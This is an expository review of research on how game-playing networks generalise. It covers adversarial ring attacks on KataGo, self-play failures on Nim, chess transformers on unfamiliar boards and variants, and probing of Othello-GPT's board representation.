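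The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than humans. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, and the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker loses to amateurs, so it is not a better Go player in general. The exploit also works without a computer's precision. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used rings to beat several other Go programs.

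Any Go program will have some weaknesses, because the game is too large for anyone to compute perfect play, and Wang and colleagues used about 14% of KataGo's training compute to find this one. The result is informative because the judgement KataGo got wrong is so simple. People learn early to check whether a group is about to run out of liberties, and the check works just as well on a shape they have never seen. KataGo must have learned something that gives the same answer as this check in nearly all ordinary games but a different one on large rings.

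### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online introduction to the research. KataGo was then a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network might pass a running total from stone to stone. If the total from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north, the network would pass a total of four to the western neighbour.

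This procedure can give the right total on a chain or a branching group. On a ring, messages can travel all the way round, and the network can count the same liberties two or three times, so a group in danger appears to have plenty. To count correctly, the network would need to track which liberties it had already included. Wu estimates that large rings of this kind occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to favor the more complicated procedure.

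He was more than 70% confident in the general idea. In many positions, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded, which is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without, and found that the network's internal activity differed sharply in a few places at layer 26. Retraining on rings changed the activity in the same places. Neither finding shows that the network was counting liberties, let alone counting them twice.

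Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the convolution part of the explanation. They trained a Go program that uses a transformer, which does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The program reached roughly the level of the best human players, but still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits. It also lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

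The researchers conclude that convolution is not the cause and suggest that self-play training is a likely one, because an opponent that plays the same way may discourage exploration. The transformer result is evidence against the network miscounting only because information must pass between neighbours. The rarity of rings remains a plausible cause, since a transformer could also learn a simple procedure that works in 99.9% of games.

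### Retraining on ring positions

If rarity is the cause, adding rings to the training games should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. When researchers trained the attacker further against the new networks, it found variations of its attack that beat them.

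| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The first three results come from Wang and colleagues. The others come from Tseng and colleagues, including the 27%, which is from *Beyond the Board*. The table shows that retraining had not removed the weakness by May 2024. It does not show whether KataGo was becoming more or less robust, because the attackers differ between networks and had different amounts of training.

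Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the current attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo beat nearly all the attackers it had already faced, but the final attacker won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that had not taken part in these rounds won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

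All these attacks used rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. According to Tseng and colleagues, these differences are subtle to people and barely affect how hard the attacks are to defend against. Retraining therefore seems to have taught KataGo about particular families of rings, whereas a human beginner would learn a lesson that covers all of them. Training on a much larger and more varied set of rings might produce the general rule, much as training on thousands of levels did in CoinRun.

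They found one weakness that did not involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, although a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

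After these tests, in August 2026, KataGo's public training project switched to transformers. The project began in 2020 and has produced more than 106 million games. According to KataGo's training site, its strongest confidently rated network is now a transformer, and the developers suspect that a training problem is still holding these networks back. Nobody appears to have published a test of them on rings. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem, but KataGo's networks have also had years of extra training on known errors, which KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes as still under way in 2025.

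### Other board sizes and other rules

The same KataGo network can play on many board sizes and under several versions of the rules, which would be hard for a program trained on a single game. But KataGo's self-play games already include different sizes and rules, so this generalisation is within its training distribution. More specialised training still helps. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that a version trained for several more months on 9x9 boards became much stronger there than the main networks.

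In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) ran a small experiment on a program trained without such variety. Players try to get four in a row on a 7 by 7 board with one blocked square. The first player can always win with perfect play, wherever the blocked square is. Tan and Motani trained a program of the AlphaZero type with the block in the centre, then moved the block one square diagonally. The program could no longer win as first player, and in some of the new layouts it still failed when given more search. Two programs that relied on search without a trained network still won.

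One of those programs used a scoring system that the researchers had written by hand, with points for lines of two or three, so part of the concept came from them. The other played random games to the end from each position it considered, and needed only the rules. Neither program depended on where the block had been before. The AlphaZero program generalised better once its training included at least two positions of the block, and it improved further with more variety.

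### The formula for Nim

Researchers can calculate the best move for every position in Nim, whereas in Go they can identify clear blunders but usually cannot calculate the best move. Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

In 1901, the mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete solution to Nim based on a quantity called the nim-sum. To calculate it, a player writes the size of each heap in binary, then writes 1 below each column that contains an odd number of ones and 0 below the others. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9.

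| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The player to move is losing if the nim-sum is 0 and winning otherwise. Any move from a nim-sum of 0 changes exactly one heap, so at least one column becomes odd. From any other nim-sum, the player can always make a move that restores 0. A player who keeps leaving the opponent a nim-sum of 0 eventually leaves an empty board, which also has a nim-sum of 0, and wins.

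A move wins if it reduces a heap to the nim-sum of that heap and the total. This is possible only when the result is smaller than the heap, because a move must shrink the heap. In the five-heap game, the nim-sum of 9 and 9 is 0, so removing the whole heap of nine wins. No other move wins, because the calculation gives 14 for the heap of seven and also gives a number larger than the heap for each of the smaller heaps.

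With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, the nim-sum is 15, and the player to move has three winning moves: reduce the heap of 9 to 6, the heap of 11 to 4 or the heap of 13 to 2. A person can check this with a pencil in a minute or two.

### Why most of the board gives no clue

Each column of the nim-sum is a parity function, which depends only on whether a count is odd or even. Parity is hard to learn from examples because knowing only part of the input may not help predict the answer. For example, a game might have four heaps, one of them hidden, with each heap equally likely to hold any number of counters from 0 to 7. If the visible heaps are 2, 5 and 6, their nim-sum is 1, so the player to move is losing only if the hidden heap holds one counter. If they are 3, 5 and 6, their nim-sum is 0, so that player is losing only if the hidden heap is empty. The chance of a losing position is 1 in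 8 in both cases.

In both cases the chance is 1 in 8, and it would be the same for any other visible heaps. Three-quarters of the board therefore contains no information about who is winning. In Go, by contrast, someone who sees three-quarters of the board can usually make a reasonable guess. (Nim boards with heaps of unequal maximum size do provide some clues. In the five-heap game only the largest heap can hold eight or more counters, and whenever it does, the player to move is winning.)

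This matters because a neural network learns through small changes that each reduce its error. In Go, a network that evaluates one corner correctly will predict results slightly better, and training can build on that. For pure parity, a network that correctly combines all the heaps but one may predict no better than chance. Self-play also adds wrong labels, because early games contain many blunders and the winner may have been losing for most of the game. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) cite their earlier finding that a modest rate of wrong labels can reduce a network trained on parity to guessing.

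Networks can compute parity despite these difficulties. Researchers have built networks that compute it exactly by setting the weights by hand. One design that can vary its amount of computation learned parity almost perfectly from examples, but it failed on inputs longer than those in training.

### What the Nim programs learned

In *Impartial Games* (*Machine Learning*, 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Its input was a row of ones for counters still on the board and zeros for those removed, with a marker between heaps. The formula gave them the correct answer for every position, but they used these answers only to score the networks.

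| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Legal first moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Search visits per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Value network's accuracy | 90% | Over 60% | About 50% |

With five heaps, the policy network's most probable move was a winning one much more often than a random move was. This accuracy fell with each added heap, and with seven heaps it was nearly indistinguishable from that of random play.

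Zhou and Riis treat 50% accuracy for the value network as random guessing, which is correct only if the test contains equal numbers of won and lost positions. The player to move is losing in 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions, or 10%. A network that called every position a win would therefore score 90% on the full set, which is what the trained network scored, so this score is not evidence that the network could recognise a lost position. With seven heaps, only about 6% of all positions are lost, so an accuracy near 50% is chance if the sample was balanced, and much worse than always predicting a win if it was not.

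To interpret results like these, Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering each game into positions it knows. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. They illustrate the difference with a board of one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes one counter, so neither player can make a mistake. A program can become a champion by memorising that first move, but an expert must also know what to do when the heap of two remains beside, say, 57 single counters, which depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even.

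The programs for five and six heaps had learned their opening moves. With five heaps, the policy network gave the correct first move, taking the whole heap of nine, a probability of 97.9%. With six heaps, it gave a winning move 92.8%. Yet in the five-heap position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, taking eight from the last heap. The only winning move is to take seven from that heap, which leaves 1, 2 and 3 (their nim-sum is 0) and a pair of fives that cancel each other. The reported percentages imply that the search tried this move once in its first 65,536 visits and about nine times in more than four million. The search never settled on it, even though the value network correctly rated the favoured move as bad.

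Search could sometimes correct the policy network's mistakes. In a Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the four moves to which the network gave the highest probability all lost. The winning move, taking the whole heap of ten, had only 0.29% of the search's visits after 1,024 visits, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after four million.

With seven heaps, the program had not learned the opening. The policy network spread its probabilities almost evenly over the 49 first moves, and the value network gave both players roughly equal chances in all the resulting positions. After four million visits in the search, two of the three winning moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, each less than an equal share. Zhou and Riis list the third winning move incorrectly, as taking seven counters from the heap of nine instead of taking three, so their figures don't include its share of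 the visits.

The Nim programs' ratings rose during training, though the seven-heap program's rating stopped rising after about 420 rounds. The ratings came from games against earlier versions of the same program, so they show improvement but cannot show that any program was a champion in the strict sense. KataGo beats every human in normal play but is not a champion in that sense either, because it can lose to ring attacks that begin from an ordinary empty board.

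No human players took part in the Nim experiments. Most people who play Nim probably never discover the nim-sum themselves and learn it, if at all, from someone else. The failure is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between programs and people than the failure on rings, which any competent amateur can avoid. It is good evidence that a program can keep beating its own earlier versions while learning little of the rule. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) adds that the Nim results do not diminish self-play's achievements in Go and chess.

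### A lookup table and a game without parity

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to test whether self-play or the neural network caused the problem. In the first, they replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate set of move probabilities and a separate value for each position. After each search, the program moved the stored numbers towards the search's results. Everything else about the five-heap training stayed the same. The table eventually reached about 80% accuracy, and it chose the right move about twice as often as the network did.

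On this small board, self-play and search produced data from which a learner could get most moves right, but the network did not make full use of that data. A table learns nothing about positions it has not visited, however, so it is not a model of what a network should do. A table for seven heaps would need 168 times as many entries, and the researchers did not try one, so the experiment does not show how much of the seven-heap failure comes from the network and how much from poor training data.

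The second control was a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps and can take counters only from those. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time, to have as many future turns as possible. The program learned this strategy within ten rounds of training, using the same network and the same five heaps. This result rules out a basic fault in the program or in how it represented the board. It is weaker evidence that parity was the obstacle, because taking one counter at a time is simpler than computing the nim-sum in almost every respect.

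Another reason for caution is that the networks were small, the searches were short, and Zhou and Riis did not try a wide range of designs or settings. An LSTM is also sensitive to the order of the heaps, which is irrelevant in Nim. Zhou and Riis say they aimed to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that self-play can never master the game, but elsewhere in the paper they call the limitation fundamental.

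### Showing the network the previous position

The best move in Nim depends only on the current heaps, so Zhou and Riis gave their network only those as input. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, argues that networks with limited numerical precision and noisy training cannot learn exact parity. Such a network can learn to detect a clear majority among its inputs, but parity requires it to distinguish counts that differ by one. He proposes giving the network recent positions as well.

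Queen Mary University of London's online demonstration *NIM* compares two kinds of network. One is given only the current position and tends to stay near chance. The other is also given the previous position and can learn to undo the effect of the opponent's last move.

The arithmetic explains why this is much easier. Suppose a player has taken the heap of nine and left 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a nim-sum of 0. The opponent reduces the seven to 5. The nim-sum of 7 and 5 is 2, so the nim-sum of the whole board is now 2, whatever the other heaps contain. The player only has to find a heap it can reduce to cancel this change, such as by reducing the three to 1, so the network never has to combine all the heaps.

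However, the method works only if the earlier position had a nim-sum of 0. Otherwise, the last move shows how much the nim-sum has changed but not what it is now. A winning player who makes no mistakes can always use this shortcut, since that player left a nim-sum of 0 on the previous turn. The shortcut is therefore reliable only in games of good play. With it, a program could win from a won position, but it would not find the first winning move on an unfamiliar board.

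## A chess network in positions and variants it never saw

AlphaZero and similar programs have the rules of their game built in, but a network that learns chess only from examples must learn both the rules and the strategy. Researchers can test separately how well each carries over to unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2026; first version 2025) did this with a transformer trained on ordinary chess in *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. They call making legal moves in positions unlike any in training "rule extrapolation", and making good moves in such positions "strategy adaptation".

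### Learning chess by copying

The network learned to copy Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead and plays far better than any human. Its training data paired positions from games on the chess website Lichess with the move Stockfish chose for each after 0.05 seconds. The network has 270 million weights. It takes a position as a string of 77 characters and assigns a probability to each of the 1,968 moves possible in chess, such as "e2 to e4". It plays the most probable move without any search.

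This procedure does not specify which moves are legal. Training raises the probability of Stockfish's choice at the expense of all other moves, so it treats a legal blunder as just as wrong as an illegal move, such as moving a bishop like a knight. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random pick from the full list of moves would be legal about 1.5% of the time.

In chess, a pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into another piece, usually a queen. Without such a promotion, a player can't have three knights, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers removed about 2.5 million positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, less than half a percent of the data. They trained the network on the remaining 525 million, which included many positions where a player had two knights but none where a player had three.

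They then tested the network on sets of about 1,000 positions each. Two sets came from the training distribution, three contained material of the kind they had removed, and two had the starting pieces in a new order. They designed the last set, of boards crowded with knights, to find the network's limits. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the network's move was legal, and the percentages in which it was among Stockfish's top one, three or ten moves.

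| Test positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles with removed material | 99.6 | 67.7 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| Extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 | 88.8 |
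| Starting pieces in any order | 97.0 | 22.8 | 49.9 | 84.6 |
| Boards crowded with knights | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

### Where the rules held

The network almost always made legal moves, even on boards that could not have occurred in training. All four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pin, where a piece can't move because that would expose its own king to attack. In one, the network moved Black's queen to a square where it would have given checkmate, but the move opened a line from White's queen to Black's king. The puzzles included 342 positions with a pinned piece, so four failures is few, although in many of the others the network may have had no reason to move the pinned piece.

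The network learned to play legally early in training. In one puzzle, it first spread probability almost evenly over the board, then concentrated it on its own pieces, and finally on the knight that had to move. Across many puzzles, it learned to make a legal move in ordinary positions first, then in positions with unfamiliar material. After that, it learned to give high probability to all the legal moves, again in ordinary positions first. Most of this happened in the first million of its ten million training steps, and its moves improved in quality later.

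This order makes sense because the rules of movement eliminate most of the 1,968 moves in every position. Knowing only how rooks move already improves the network's predictions, unlike knowing only part of the Nim formula.

### How much abstraction a legal move needs

Playing legally on these boards may require less abstraction than it seems to. A knight in the middle of the board can jump to the same squares whether its side has two knights or five, and the training games included moves by every kind of piece. A network that had learned how each piece moves from each square could apply the same knowledge to a third knight. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) found internal components in another chess network that could support this approach. One was active exactly on the squares that held an enemy knight, and another responded almost only to an enemy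 queen facing the player's own queen.

But legality also depends on the rest of the board. Rooks, bishops and queens need a clear path, a player in check has to deal with the threat, and a pin can involve three pieces that are far apart. The network nearly always handled these relations correctly with unfamiliar material. This is systematic generalisation, which means applying the rule that governs known parts to new combinations of them. The test was still fairly undemanding, since every part was familiar and the rules had not changed.

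Not every network trained on chess moves performs this well. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small transformers of 25 million weights to name the best move in a position, then tested them on puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves. A network trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for one trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games. Tang concludes that the kind of training position is a dominant factor, but the first network also had 244 times as many positions and much longer training, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the kind of position.

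A network with a high average score can also fail reliably in some positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such positions with an opponent that always plays legally but picks the move most likely to draw an illegal reply. They tested 24 transformers, the best of which made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The opponent forced one of the most robust, trained on 16 million human games, into an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with a familiar opening and 86% of those that began with 30 random moves by each player.

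These transformers had a harder task than the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained, because they received only the list of moves so far and had to work out the board position from it. An illegal move may therefore come from an error about where a piece stood rather than a wrong rule for moving it. The experiment still shows that a score of 97% on a random sample of boards is weaker evidence than it seems, because a similar search might find kinds of position in which the chess network usually breaks the rules, just as the attacks on KataGo found rings.

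General-purpose language models have been much less reliable in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave several of them 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves, and 500 boards with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side in random places. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8.2% of the positions reached by random moves, and 51.6% of the boards with randomly placed pieces. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 2.2% in the openings to 72% on the boards with randomly placed pieces, but the 72% overstates how often it broke the rules, because it includes the 14.4% of answers that were not in valid chess notation.

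Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and letting GPT-5 reason for longer reduced its illegal moves in all three groups. The language models were also tested on different boards from the chess network. Still, a small network trained only on chess followed the rules on nearly all of its unfamiliar boards, while much larger models with far broader training often did not. Pleiss and colleagues argue that a player who knows the rules should be able to follow them just as well in unfamiliar positions, since checking whether a move is legal takes the same few steps in every position. By that standard, the chess network came much closer to knowing the rules than these language models did.

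### One good move or ten

The network's rate of agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell much further than its rate of legal moves, but this measure exaggerates the decline in its play. In many positions several moves are about equally good, and even Stockfish doesn't always choose the same one. When the researchers ran a newer version of Stockfish with a deeper search on 100 ordinary game positions, it matched the original training labels in only 63. The network's 56% on such positions is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

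Puzzles give a fairer comparison, because Lichess selects positions in which every move except the solution would make the player's position considerably worse. The network's agreement with Stockfish fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% on puzzles with unfamiliar material. The share it solved completely fell from 58.8% to 54.7%, although the unfamiliar puzzles were slightly shorter. Some skill in choosing moves therefore carried over as well, at least to positions with a clear tactic.

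The top-ten measure also has problems. A player has at most 20 legal first moves from a shuffled starting position, and only 12 excluding single-square pawn moves, which Stockfish and the network seldom choose. A random choice from those 12 would match one of ten given moves 83% of the time, so the network's top-ten score of 85% to 89% is little evidence of skill. Its top-three score of about 50% is better evidence, since a random choice would score 25%. For boards with extra pieces, the top-ten score leaves out nearly half of the sample, because the excluded boards had fewer than ten legal moves.

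The network's first moves in Chess960 suggest that it adapted little to the new arrangement of the pieces. In three-quarters of the 925 positions where its move was legal, it advanced either the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares. Stockfish varied its moves much more and chose one of those two in 28% of the positions. A program that always advanced the d-pawn two squares would have matched Stockfish's move 16% of the time, not far below the network's rate of 23%. Both pawn moves are sound in many arrangements, so the network may simply have been repeating moves that often work.

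On the boards crowded with knights, the network's choices were close to random. Its scores there are roughly what a player would get by picking at random from 50 to 80 legal moves, and a board with that many knights can easily have that many legal moves.

### Full games with shuffled pieces

According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed Chess960 in 1996 to remove the advantage of memorised openings. The pieces on each player's back row start in one of 960 arrangements. Apart from some details of castling, the rules are those of ordinary chess, so the variant is an input shift. Playing a whole game tests whether a network can keep choosing good moves in the positions that follow from its own moves.

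The researchers entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings, levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Each pair of players played 100 games. The network also played 100 very fast games of ordinary chess, 100 games of Chess960, and 50 games of a variant called Horde on Lichess. In the table, a tournament score counts a draw as half a win.

| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
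|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in tournament games | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Network's tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Score of the weakest engine | 19% | 23% | 27% |
| Network's place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Share of Lichess players rated below it | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The network finished just behind level 3 in ordinary chess but behind level 1 in Chess960. Its performance dropped even though Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 tournament, and the pieces had left their most unusual squares by the time the network took over. The network's ability to follow the rules declined much less than its playing strength, and it made an illegal move about once in 156 turns.

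Relative to other players on Lichess, the network was nearly as strong in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, lose the benefit of memorised openings and patterns in Chess960, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position. If so, the gap on Lichess is small partly because the network's opponents share its weakness. The comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't choose the opponents. The network played people in 14% of its ordinary games and 57% of its Chess960 games, and played other programs in the rest. Its opponents' average rating was also much higher in Chess960.

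### Thirty-six pawns and no king

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has. Playing Black therefore involves a rule change as well as a strange board, and the network's input doesn't include the new goal. The input does show that the white king is missing, but the network could not have learned from its training positions what that means.

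The network still made legal moves 96% of the time in Horde. If errors were independent, it would get through 40 moves without an illegal one only 19% of the time, compared with 97% in ordinary chess. It played against five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports variants, because ordinary Stockfish can't play for Black's goal. The network finished last, and on Lichess it ranked above only one player in twelve.

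Mészáros and colleagues were surprised that the network did better as Black than as White under the new goal. They report 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black, but their table shows 45 wins as Black, and 76 is the total for both colours. Black also won 61% of the games between the engines, so the variant may favour Black. The researchers note that the network behaved as if capturing pieces was a good strategy. Capturing is usually good in ordinary chess too, so a habit learned there may have helped the network reach a goal it had no information about.

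Strategy can also fail to carry over even when a player knows the new rules, because old habits may become harmful. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan ran tournaments in seven chess variants between programs that weighted 11 strategic features differently. Six features helped in some games and hurt in others, and in five variants the most important feature was different from the one in standard chess.

Language models allow a fairer test than Horde did, because researchers can describe the new rules to them. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* did this with atomic chess, in which every capture causes an explosion that also destroys nearby pieces. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same positions under ordinary and atomic rules, and their moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap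 but did not close it. The models used the description to some extent, since their play collapsed without it. Yet they often worked out correctly that a move would fail under the atomic rules and then chose it anyway. The gap appeared only in positions selected because the habits of ordinary chess conflict with the atomic rules, and a comparison without that selection hid it.

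## Othello-GPT and whether a move predictor knows the board

The chess network that copied Stockfish received the whole position as its input. A network that receives only a list of moves has to work out the position, and researchers have studied this most closely in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a square may change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves shows which squares are full but not their current colours.

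### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from the moves played so far, such as F4 or D6. It was not given the rules or a picture of the board. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to B4.

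Because the players moved at random, good legal moves were no more likely than bad ones. The best a network can do is give every legal move equal probability, so the task tests knowledge of the rules without involving strategy. On new games, Othello-GPT's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Another version, trained on about 112,000 games between human experts, chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

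The low error rate required a lot of training data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven had error rates below 0.1% when trained on the full set of random games. With 2 million games, the rates were between about 8% and 17%, and with 20,000 games most were above 25%. A person can learn which moves are legal from a short explanation and a few examples.

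### A missing opening

Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all, but Li and colleagues also tested directly whether memorisation explained its low error rate. They trained a new network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, so a quarter of all possible games were missing. The new network's error rate was 0.02%. They do not specify whether every test game began with C5. If only a quarter did, and those games contained all the errors, the error rate in them would still be only about 0.08%.

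The network therefore did not need to have seen the same sequence of moves before. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, different sequences can lead to the same board, so some boards that follow a C5 opening probably also occurred in the training games. C5 was still a common move later in those games, and all the usual patterns of discs remained in the data. A network with many separate rules, each about a few squares, could pass this test as easily as one with a single general rule.

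### Reading a square from the network's activity

Li and colleagues looked for the state of the board in Othello-GPT's internal activity. After each move, every layer of the network produces 512 numbers, which the next layer uses. If the network keeps track of the board, these numbers should contain the state of each square. The researchers recorded the numbers during many games and trained probes, small classifiers that use them to predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. They tested the probes on activity they hadn't used for training. The best probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 47% for always guessing "empty".

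An accurate probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the moves completely determine the board. Even if the network only passed along the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This probe got 26% of the squares wrong, so training had made the board much easier to read from the network.

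But a network may contain information that it doesn't use. The activity might reveal the colour of E6 as a by-product of some other calculation, without affecting the predicted moves. Testing for this requires changing the activity.

### Changing one disc

Suppose the network has processed the first part of a game and the probe classifies E6 as white. The researchers make small changes to the 512 numbers until the probe classifies E6 as black, then let the network continue. The next layer partly restores the original colour because it also receives unaltered information from earlier moves, so the researchers repeat the change at every layer up to the last. They then compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there are eight legal moves, they take the network's eight most probable moves and count the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing.

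They did this 1,000 times with boards that could occur in a real game. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity unchanged. The network's later layers were therefore using the information the probe had found.

In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This test is more demanding than the missing opening because these boards could not have occurred in training in any order of moves. The result shows that the step from the board to the legal moves works outside the training distribution, at least on boards that differ by one square from those the network had reached. It doesn't test the step from the moves to the board, because the intervention bypasses that step.

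### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues had little success with linear probes, which multiply each of the 512 numbers by a fixed weight and add up the results. These probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time when trained to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, compared with about 75% when trained to identify whether it was black or white.

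A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's, so "mine" and "theirs" contain the same information as "black" and "white" if one knows whose turn it is. A linear probe can't convert between them, because its weights stay the same on every turn. Storing the board as "mine" and "theirs" is more useful for finding legal moves, because players of both colours need a line of the opponent's discs with one of their own at the end. The network had found an abstraction in the sense used here, since it dropped the player's colour, which makes no difference to the rule.

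This also made the interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at each layer, instead of adjusting the activity in many small steps. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so the network had never encountered a game in which a played square became empty.

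Yuan and Søgaard object that a trained probe can pick up misleading correlations and doesn't show how a model represents the board as a whole. They tested whether a linear transformation could map the internal activity of one model onto that of another. The models were very similar, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence that they had learned the board. But the comparison used the final layer, which feeds directly into the predictions, so models that predict the same legal moves might be similar there whether or not they store the board.

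When the models had to produce two moves in a row instead of one, their error rate rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%, much more than two separate chances of a rare mistake would explain.

### Hundreds of small rules

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each one, flipping the trapped discs. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as moves to do this. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it must work out the board in some other way.

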